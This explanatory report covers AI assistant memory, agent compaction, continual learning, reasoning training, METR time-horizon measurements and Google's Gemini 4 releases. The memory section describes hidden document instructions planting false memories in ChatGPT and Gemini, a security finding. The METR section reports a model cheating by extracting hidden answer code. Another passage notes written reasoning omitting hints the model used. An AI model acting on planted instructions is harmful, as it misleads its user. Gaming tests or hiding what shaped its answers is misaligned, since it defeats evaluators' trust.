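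A hundred such notes of 30 tokens each add 3,000 tokens to a prompt, which costs about a fifth of a cent at Gemini 3.7 Flash's 2026 price. Sending a million tokens of old conversations instead would cost 75 cents each time, before any caching discount.

When there are too many notes to insert, software has to choose among them. A common method converts every note into a vector that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's new message, and retrieves the notes whose vectors are closest. This works well for finding a note about cameras when someone asks about a camera, but it is less likely to find a note about a trip to hospital after eating peanuts when someone asks for a dessert recipe, because the two texts seem to be about different subjects.

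The first version of ChatGPT's memory depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, so it missed much of what users mentioned in passing. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all past chats as well, and free users got a lighter version that June. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process called dreaming goes through many conversations and writes a combined picture of the user. Willison had called the original design "delightfully simple" because users could view a list of notes and delete any of them. He was much less happy with its successor, which he criticized in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025).

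Old notes also go out of date. A user who tells ChatGPT "I'm in Singapore" may still get restaurant suggestions there weeks after flying home. Notes can also contradict one another, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works*. In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing the system with a new version of dreaming that revises notes over time, for instance by changing a planned trip to the past tense once it is over. Users can read and correct a summary. OpenAI reports that, on its own tests, the new version is better at recalling facts about users and following their preferences.

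Google and Anthropic followed. Google let paying Gemini users save facts about themselves in November 2024 and added recall of past chats in February 2025. Anthropic gave Claude a memory for business customers in September 2025 and for paying individuals a month later. Claude's memory works much like ChatGPT's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as a separate database that Claude consults as it would a web link or an attached file. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude's memory was on by default even for free users, though only paying users could search their old chats. Gemini's memory required a personal account with the activity setting switched on.

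Companies now also compete over these notes. In March 2026 Google released a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user asks the old assistant for a record of what it has stored and pastes it into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a record contains less of what people said than of what "a system decided" they meant. The new assistant can therefore store the old one's wrong guesses as facts.

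An accurate note can still do harm if it appears in the wrong conversation. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026), a journalist who has used these assistants for years argues that accumulated memories can make answers worse and recommends clearing them regularly. This is one user's experience, but the explanation is plausible because every inserted note can influence the reply.

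Stored notes create privacy problems that a context window doesn't. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature, it warned that deleting a chat does not delete the memories drawn from it, which users have to remove separately. It also said it was training ChatGPT not to save sensitive details, such as health information, unless asked. A temporary chat neither uses nor creates memories, but users have to open one before mentioning anything private.

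Outsiders can also plant notes in a chatbot's memory. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document or web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. He did the same with Gemini in early 2025, using a document whose instructions took effect when the user later typed an ordinary word such as "yes". A malicious document normally affects only the conversation it appears in, but a note it plants can affect every conversation that follows, and the user may have no reason to link the effects to the document. ChatGPT shows a notice when it updates its memory, which helps only if the user reads it.

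### Summaries and note files in agents

Agents also need notes within a single task, because hours of work can fill even a large window with file contents, test results and records of failed attempts. The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the surrounding software has the model summarise the work so far, then opens a new window containing the original instructions, the summary and perhaps the last few steps. For example, an agent that has used 190,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window might write a 4,000-token summary. This frees most of the window, but the agent loses any detail that isn't carried over and that it can't look up elsewhere. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to continue a task across several windows in this way.

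Many agents also keep files. At the start of each session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where users can record a project's conventions. An agent can also maintain its own progress file, listing which parts are finished and which tests still fail. Unlike a summary in the context window, a file remains after the program closes, and people can read and correct it.

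The typical failure is a bad summary. If a user tells the agent at the start not to touch a certain database and the summary omits this, the rule is missing from the next window unless the software has kept the original instruction. A guess that the agent made in the first hour can also appear in the summary as an established fact.

Memory systems can lose useful information when they summarise conversations. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) reports that MemPalace, an open-source memory system, retrieved a relevant past session for 96.6% of test questions when it stored conversations word for word, but for only 84.2% when it stored compressed summaries.

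### Testing long-term memory

That test was LongMemEval, one of the most widely used memory benchmarks. It has 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant, which can exceed a million tokens over hundreds of sessions. *MemOps* (2026) lists the five abilities LongMemEval tests: extracting information, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing when a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

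High scores on LongMemEval may reflect successful retrieval rather than correct answers. MemPalace's 96.6% is the share of questions for which at least one of the five sessions it retrieved contained the answer, and no language model had to answer the questions. Its developers had earlier advertised 100%, then replaced that figure with 98.4% on held-out questions. They said they had gained the last 0.6 percentage points by inspecting specific wrong answers, which they described as teaching to the test.

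Scores for complete answers can be far lower. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four open models in October, using different methods to choose which parts of the history to give them. With only the most recent part, Qwen answered 9.0% of questions correctly, LLaMA 7.6% and GLM-4 16.0%. A hybrid selection method raised these scores to 45.4%, 41.6% and 43.8%. Mistral did best with recent text alone, scoring 66.4%, compared with 57.6% for the hybrid method. None of the four scored above 38.0% with the whole history, so all of them did better with a well-chosen part of it. These models are weaker than the current Gemini, GPT and Claude, which may make better use of a full history.

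It is also hard to tell whether a high score on the benchmark comes from a good memory system or a good model. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that, as context windows grow, scores increasingly reflect the underlying model's reasoning ability. Newer tests are more specific. Memora, introduced in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), tests whether systems avoid using memories that later events have made invalid, the problem behind the restaurant suggestions in Singapore. MemOps checks whether a system detects that it should change a memory, makes the change and then uses it.

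### Changing the weights after release

Long context windows and saved notes don't let a model improve with practice. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares current models to people with a form of amnesia who know a great deal but can't form new lasting memories. A coding assistant with a note about a mistake has to read and apply the note every time, whereas a human programmer eventually stops making the mistake. Continual learning would let a model keep updating its weights from experience after release.

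Google's best-known research on this began with *Titans*, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni released at the end of 2024. They added to a language model a small neural network that serves as its memory and continues to train while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory network M learns to return v when it receives k. Its error is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖², and after each token it updates itself in two steps:

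Sₜ = η Sₜ₋₁ − θ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − α) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The gradient tends to be large when the input is unexpected, which the paper calls surprise. θ sets the size of the step, η carries over part of the previous change so that text after a surprising token also affects the memory, and α controls how quickly old content fades.

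In a toy version, the memory is a single number that starts at 0, with k = 1, v = 2, θ = 0.25, and η and α both 0. The first time the token appears, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4, so the memory moves from 0 to 1. The second time, the gradient is −2 and the memory moves to 1.5. The third time, the memory moves to 1.75. Each repetition produces less surprise, so it changes the memory less.

Unlike a key-value cache, the memory network stays the same size however long the text is, but it has to compress what it reads and can lose details. The researchers reported good results on needle tests beyond 2 million tokens, using models with fewer than a billion parameters. These experiments tested memory within one long text. To remember a user from one day to the next, a product would also have to save that user's version of the memory network and load it again.

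*Nested Learning*, which Behrouz and colleagues published in 2025, extends the idea to the whole model. An ordinary transformer has parts that change with every token, such as its key-value cache, and weights that don't change after training. *Nested Learning* treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each updated at its own rate. In the experimental model, Hope, some blocks of parameters update often to adapt to the current text, while others update less often to keep what stays useful for longer. Google reported that Hope did better than comparable transformers on language and long-context tests, but Hope was also a small model.

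Updating a model's weights to learn from a token takes about three times as many calculations as reading the token. Storage is also a problem if every user gets a personal version, because a full copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take 140 GB per person. Updating only a small added module would need much less. When this kind of learning fails, it is typically because new training overwrites older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

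Errors in the weights are also harder to undo than errors in notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a company can delete a harmful document from a database but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Testing is harder too, because a model that keeps learning may no longer behave like the version that passed its safety tests.

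Recent results suggest that the technique does not yet work reliably. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) describes experiments in October that trained short texts into a model's weights and then asked questions about them. On a simple needle test with texts of 1,024 tokens, even the baseline method did well with Qwen3.5 models. Its accuracy dropped sharply on harder needle tests, where an improved method called ACE did better. Results on realistic tasks with up to 7,000 tokens were limited, although those tasks were also hard for models with the full text in their context window.

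As far as public documentation shows, no Gemini, GPT or Claude model released by early December 2026 updates its weights as people use it. DeepSeek likewise listed online learning among the "future paradigms" it wanted to explore when it presented V4. Users' conversations can still affect later models through training. OpenAI said in its 2024 announcement that it may train future models on what individual users write, including their memories, unless they opt out. Whatever a model learns this way applies to everyone who uses it, and deleting a saved memory doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it.

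## 2024 to 2026: from step-by-step reasoning to planning long tasks

In May 2023, Google also expected to add planning to Gemini. Hassabis said that summer that he wanted to do this by putting an AlphaGo-style search program on top of a language model. Labs instead achieved planning by training the language model itself to write out its reasoning before it answers and to correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024.

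### Training on checkable answers

A transformer performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a model that must answer a hard problem at once has to solve it within that amount. Writing intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, gives the model more computation and leaves partial results in the context window for later steps to use. By 2022 researchers had shown that prompting models to write such steps improved their arithmetic. OpenAI then trained o1 to write them well.

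OpenAI published little about its method, but DeepSeek described a similar one for its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts each problem several times. A program checks only the final results, by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code, and gives each attempt a score r of 1 or 0. Training then compares the attempts with one another:

A = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

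Training makes the tokens in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model can learn to reason without demonstrations. Attempts that double-check a result or abandon a failing approach reach the right answer more often, so training strengthens those behaviors. But one score has to cover thousands of tokens, and *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit.

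Checkable answers also avoided a problem Hassabis had conceded, that goals are hard to specify outside games. Labs concentrated on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check for success almost as easily as in Go.

Google's first model of this kind was the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released in December 2024. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the next generation extended thinking to images, sound and video. Google had put more computing power into reinforcement learning, including on tasks that required several actions and tool use. It based rewards on scores from other models as well as on checkable answers. Such scores allow training on work that no program can check, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

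The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a rough comparison of the two routes. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof, which used AlphaZero-style search over formal proofs, along with a separate geometry system. People translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. They earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. A year later a version of Gemini called Deep Think worked from the ordinary wording, kept to the contest's time limit and earned 35 points, enough for gold. The change in method may not explain the whole gain, because the problems were different and the underlying models had improved. Deep Think also still used a simple form of search, exploring several solutions in parallel.

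### Trading computing for accuracy

A thinking budget limits the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 adjusts the length of its reasoning automatically, but a developer can set a budget to control the cost.

Thinking can add a lot to the cost of an answer, because Google charges for thinking tokens at the output price. At Gemini 3.7 Flash's 2026 rate of $3.75 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs about 0.2 cents, or 7.7 cents if the model first uses 20,000 thinking tokens. At 200 tokens a second, the thinking also increases the wait from 2.5 seconds to 102.

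OpenAI's results for o1 on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad team, show that long reasoning improved accuracy more than repeated attempts did. GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, solved 12% of the problems. The full o1 model solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts used 64 times the computing but raised the score only to 83%. Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

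Majority voting can also make a model less accurate. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 65% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 35%.

### How an agent carries out a task

An agent repeatedly plans, acts, observes the results and revises its plan. The software around the model, called a harness, provides tools and carries out the model's requests to use them. Suppose a clinic asks a coding agent to find out why its website shows some appointments a day early. The harness sends the model the clinic's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a plan to reproduce the fault, find the code that handles dates, repair it and run the tests.

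The model first outputs a request to search the code for date functions. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context window. From these, the model infers that a time-zone conversion is wrong, and it requests an edit and a test run. Two of the 40 tests fail, both for appointments made by phone, which the clinic's software stores in local time. The original plan covered only one fault, so the model adds a step to handle phone bookings separately and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final report instead of another request, or when it reaches a limit on time or tokens.

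Revision matters more as tasks get longer. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and any unrepaired error ruins the result, an agent that repairs nothing completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Noticing and repairing half of its errors raises that to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes than earlier models and repair more of them, because reinforcement learning rewards them for recovering. Some errors can't be repaired, though, such as a mistake in an email the agent has already sent.

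A model can also lose track of its plan during a long task. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* notes that a single model usually does both the planning and the execution, so small errors can accumulate until it no longer follows any workable strategy. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue through a harness in Gemini Plays Pokémon, an independent developer's project. But Google reported that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of forming new plans. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) includes memory failures among the ways agents break down on longer tasks. Agents keep notes and summaries partly to prevent such failures.

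### Measuring tasks by human working time

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them much faster than the experts do.

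The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

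probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.67. On that curve, a model has a 72% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of less than a minute, but this extrapolates from two rounded numbers, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure such a horizon accurately.

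In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimate, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The table gives METR's estimates from the revised suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is as reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

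| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

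The intervals widen because the suite has few tasks that the newest models fail. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. The testing software also affects the results. When METR switched to new software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes.

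Cheating also became a problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the software had scored as successes.

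*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which might also affect the trend.

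On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on abilities that matter for AI research. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are again estimates.

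### Work that a program cannot score

Models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There were too few of these tasks to draw a trend line like the one for software.

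Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI. Faisal gives his estimates of the 80% horizon on this work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

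The comparison is indirect because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, an objection he addresses. But METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. The direction of Naam's result is therefore unsurprising. Its size suggests that a model that can plan a week of well-specified programming may still be unreliable on a short task with unclear requirements.

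### Computer use

Many everyday tasks involve websites and programs that have no special interface for AI. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer through its screen. The harness sends a screenshot, the model outputs a mouse position or text to type, and the harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Coding agents use the same loop, but in computer use the observations are harder to interpret and an action may be a purchase. The first version completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work on which people scored about 72%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a revised version of the benchmark.

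Google introduced its own browser agent, Project Mariner, as a research prototype in December 2024. By May 2025 it could work on up to ten tasks at once, such as looking up information and making bookings, though handling more tasks at once does not require a longer plan for any of them. US subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan could use it by then. In *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, Google announced that it would also bring computer use to Gemini's developer service, and it released a Gemini 2.5 model for computer use in October 2025.

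### Planning by simulation

In the same announcement, Google returned to something close to Hassabis's original idea. It wanted to extend Gemini 2.5 Pro into a "world model" that could "make plans and imagine new experiences" by simulating aspects of the world. Google saw this as a critical step towards a universal assistant that would act for its user on any device.

A world model predicts what would happen after a possible action, so a program can use it to compare sequences of actions before choosing one. A robot that has to fetch a cup from under a stack of plates could predict that pulling the cup out would bring the plates down, and lift the plates off first. The rules of Go provide such predictions exactly, but a model of a kitchen has to learn them, and small errors grow as it simulates further ahead.

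Google's most visible progress has been in simulating environments. Its Genie 2 model could generate an interactive 3D environment from a single picture. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated worlds from a text description at 24 frames a second and kept them consistent for a few minutes. In January 2026 Google opened it to some subscribers in sessions of up to 60 seconds. Google has also placed SIMA, an agent that plays video games, in worlds made by Genie 3 to practise, which is different from an assistant consulting a simulation before it acts.

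The Gemini Robotics models plan mainly in words. In the September 2025 version, one model reasons about the scene, looks up information and divides a job into steps, and a second model turns each step into movements. If someone asks a robot to sort rubbish, the first model can search for the local recycling rules before it chooses a bin for each object. The first model's successor came in July 2026 and was a specialised version of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says the model's strengths include directing tools and detecting whether an action has succeeded, and prohibits its use for safety-critical work. The model takes in video but outputs only text. Google has shown simulated worlds and robots that follow written plans, but it has not publicly documented the kind of Gemini model envisaged in the 2025 announcement, one that chooses its actions by simulating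 their outcomes.

### Whether written reasoning is planning

Sceptics have argued that language models imitate the plans in their training data instead of working out what each action would do. Researchers test this claim with formal planning problems, which specify a starting state, a goal, and the conditions and effects of every permitted action. In a simple example, a robot arm must rearrange stacks of blocks and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A classical planner, a program built for such problems, searches systematically through the states that the permitted actions can produce.

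*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025), which includes results for models from 2026, provides the strongest evidence that current models can plan. The tasks were newly created, so the models could not have memorised the solutions, and a program verified every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while GPT-3.5 had solved none. The best classical planner solved 234, a difference too small to establish whether it or Gemini is better.

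The paper also tested models on the same problems with all meaningful names, such as "lift", replaced by random strings, which doesn't change the logic. Gemini's results declined, though it stayed competitive with the best planners. A model that only imitated familiar plans should have failed almost completely. The decline could still mean that Gemini relies on familiar words, though people would probably also do worse on such a puzzle.

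*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) better supports the sceptics. It compares models working alone with a system in which AI agents first convert the problem into a formal planning language. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90% in the fourth, while GPT-5.4 alone did much worse. But Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system. Current models evidently differ considerably in how reliably they plan unaided, so one model's failure doesn't show that models can't plan through written reasoning.

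All these tests measure the quality of the finished plan, not how the model arrived at it. In 2025 Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the second line began, the model's internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had chosen an ending and composed the line to reach it, without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning can also omit what determined an answer. In another Anthropic study that year, researchers added hints to questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one.

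## 2025 to 2026: how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned their versions

By late 2025, Google Cloud was advertising Gemini 3 to business customers as a model with "advanced tool use and planning", suited to long tasks across a company's systems. Two and a half years earlier, Pichai had described planning as a future innovation.

It is harder to find out how a lab decides what goes into each version. Sometimes an executive announces a plan beforehand, and outsiders can compare it with what happened. More often, they have to infer the plan from release dates, prices and model cards. This is less reliable, because a series of releases can look deliberate even if it resulted from a delay. Both kinds of evidence exist for Google's move from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4.

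### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and updated it to 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed in May, but the larger 3.5 Pro, due in June, did not appear. On 21 July Google launched three smaller models instead: 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of 3.5 Flash with extra training in finding and fixing security flaws. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reported that partners were still testing 3.5 Pro. Google had meanwhile started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4.

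Google promised 3.5 Pro "as soon as it's ready", but seems never to have released it to the public. Google DeepMind's list of model cards did not include it as of 5 November. In the largest tier, the list goes from 3.1 Pro in February to Gemini 4 Argon in October, so customers who wanted Google's most capable model waited 236 days between general releases.

Competition may have caused the delay. In July Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding, including coding by agents, and a new flagship that trailed its rivals there would have made Google look bad. If that is why Google waited, a rival's strong model delayed the release rather than hastening it. But outsiders could not have told this apart from a delay caused by a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

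### The plan for Gemini 4

Pichai gave the fullest account of Google's plan on a call with financial analysts that month. According to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), he said the next generation would need "much larger base models". He wanted Google to compete at the level "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out".

A new base model takes months to develop, so a lab has to aim for the level its rivals will have reached by the time it is released. At METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, the leading models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can handle, would grow to about four times its current level in six months. A lab that spent those six months building a model to match today's best would release one with about a quarter of its rivals' time horizon.

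The lab must also choose the model's size before pre-training begins. It can change post-training a few weeks before release, for instance by adding more coding tasks, but changing the size generally means repeating pre-training. If Google expected rivals to have larger base models by the end of 2026, it had to commit its chips well before it could see those models.

Pichai didn't say whether a "larger" model would have more parameters in total or use more of them for each token. The two can grow separately in a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind describes as a sparse mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If such a model had 1 trillion parameters and used 50 billion of them for each token, doubling the number of experts would roughly double the total, and the chips would have to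 store all of it, but the computing per token would hardly change. Using twice as many experts for each token would take more computing and make every answer more expensive.

Outsiders also cannot check whether Gemini 4 is much larger. When Google announced Carbon, the second Gemini 4 model, it did not disclose the parameter count or say whether the architecture was new (Franzen 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*).

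The analysts also asked how Google divides its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, between its own teams and outside customers. Pichai replied that the first priority was having enough to compete at the frontier in developing AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Some of those customers are competitors. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs, so Google's chips help to build Claude as well as Gemini. Google presumably has to honour such contracts, so the priority matters most for chips it has not yet promised.

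Google planned to keep updating Flash while Gemini 4 was in training. Pichai said the company was aiming to release Flash models "almost at a monthly cadence", with further progress in coding by agents. Google kept to this plan for a while, releasing 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash in early September. The updates gave Google something to offer programmers without taking many chips from Gemini 4, though this is an inference, since Pichai presented the two plans separately.

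Based on earlier releases, 9to5Google expected Gemini 4 in November or December. Google announced Argon on 30 September, 71 days after saying that the pre-training run had started. A run of about two months would have left almost no time for post-training and safety tests. Google therefore probably started the run well before mentioning it in July, and must have decided on the model's size even earlier.

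### New leadership at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up daily management of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge of Google DeepMind, including Gemini's development and the Gemini app teams. Jeff Dean, whose first big project as chief scientist had been Gemini, left Google after 27 years. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, were starting an independent research company with Google as a founding investor.

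Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on the future of AGI, and Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture". Companies usually describe such changes kindly, so Hassabis may still have lost his job because of the missed launch. The change came only weeks after it, and Pichai also wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and was concentrating on the areas where it needed to improve.

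The change probably had little effect on the design of Gemini 4, because pre-training was already under way. Hassabis also wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been looking after the Gemini models "for a while". Kavukcuoglu may have had more influence over how Google divided Gemini 4 into products.

### Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google named the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements instead of calling them Pro and Flash. It released four of them in five weeks. The prices below come from Willison (2026), who tried each model when it came out.

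| Model | Announced | General release | Dollars per million tokens, input / output | Intended use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 2 / 10, then 4 / 20 from 1 December | Office work, cyber defence, creative writing |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 2 / 10, then 4 / 20 from 1 December | The hardest long projects and deep research |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | 1.50 / 7.50 | Everyday coding and quick work by agents |
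| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 3 / 15 | Reasoning in software, office work and science |

Argon and Carbon went to selected cyber defenders first, while Hydrogen and Neon went straight to general release. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) describes Argon, and a comparison chart that Google published with Neon describes the other three.

The element names are not a reliable ranking of the models. Hydrogen, named after the lightest element, is the cheapest model, but Google recommends Carbon for the hardest work even though carbon is lighter than neon and argon. Hydrogen took over much of Flash's role. It costs the same as 3.6 Flash did in July, and Google made it the free model and used it in Search.

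Argon's place in the plan is unclear. On 12 November Google recommended both Carbon and Argon for difficult design decisions, and said that Argon responded faster and used fewer tokens. The chart of 18 November left Argon out, 36 days after its general release. Neon's arrival may have made Argon redundant. Google may also have always meant Argon as a temporary flagship, though it would then be odd to have recommended it six days before the chart. By early December Google was describing Carbon as its strongest model, Hydrogen as the fast one and Neon as a bridge between them, according to a post reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

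A model's tier no longer determines what a task costs, because users can also choose how long the model thinks. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the "high" setting, Hydrogen, the cheaper model, used 5,311 output tokens and its drawing cost 4 cents, while Carbon, the flagship, used 20,305 tokens and its drawing cost 20 cents. At "xhigh", a setting that Carbon lacks, Hydrogen used 31,477 tokens and its drawing cost 24 cents, more than Carbon's, though it finished in about two and a half minutes, compared with four for Carbon. This comparison uses one prompt and Carbon's introductory price. At full price, Carbon's drawing would have cost 41 cents.

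Google also intends the tiers to work together. In Antigravity, its programming tool, the Orchestrator option pairs Hydrogen with other models, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*. Google suggests using a stronger model to design a system and Hydrogen to write the code and run the tests. In the clinic example from the previous section, Carbon might work out why appointments appear a day early, and Hydrogen would make the edits. Because Hydrogen is cheaper, this saves money if the plan is good, but if it isn't, Hydrogen has to detect the error and hand the task back.

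Google emphasised long tasks for its stronger models. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model with "long horizon capabilities", and Google said its teams had seen Carbon run for days. That is how long the program ran, not a time horizon in METR's sense.

### The Gemini family tree

Google's model cards make it possible to draw most of the Gemini 3 family. Each model in this tree is based on the one above it at the next level out:

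- Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025)
  - Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026)
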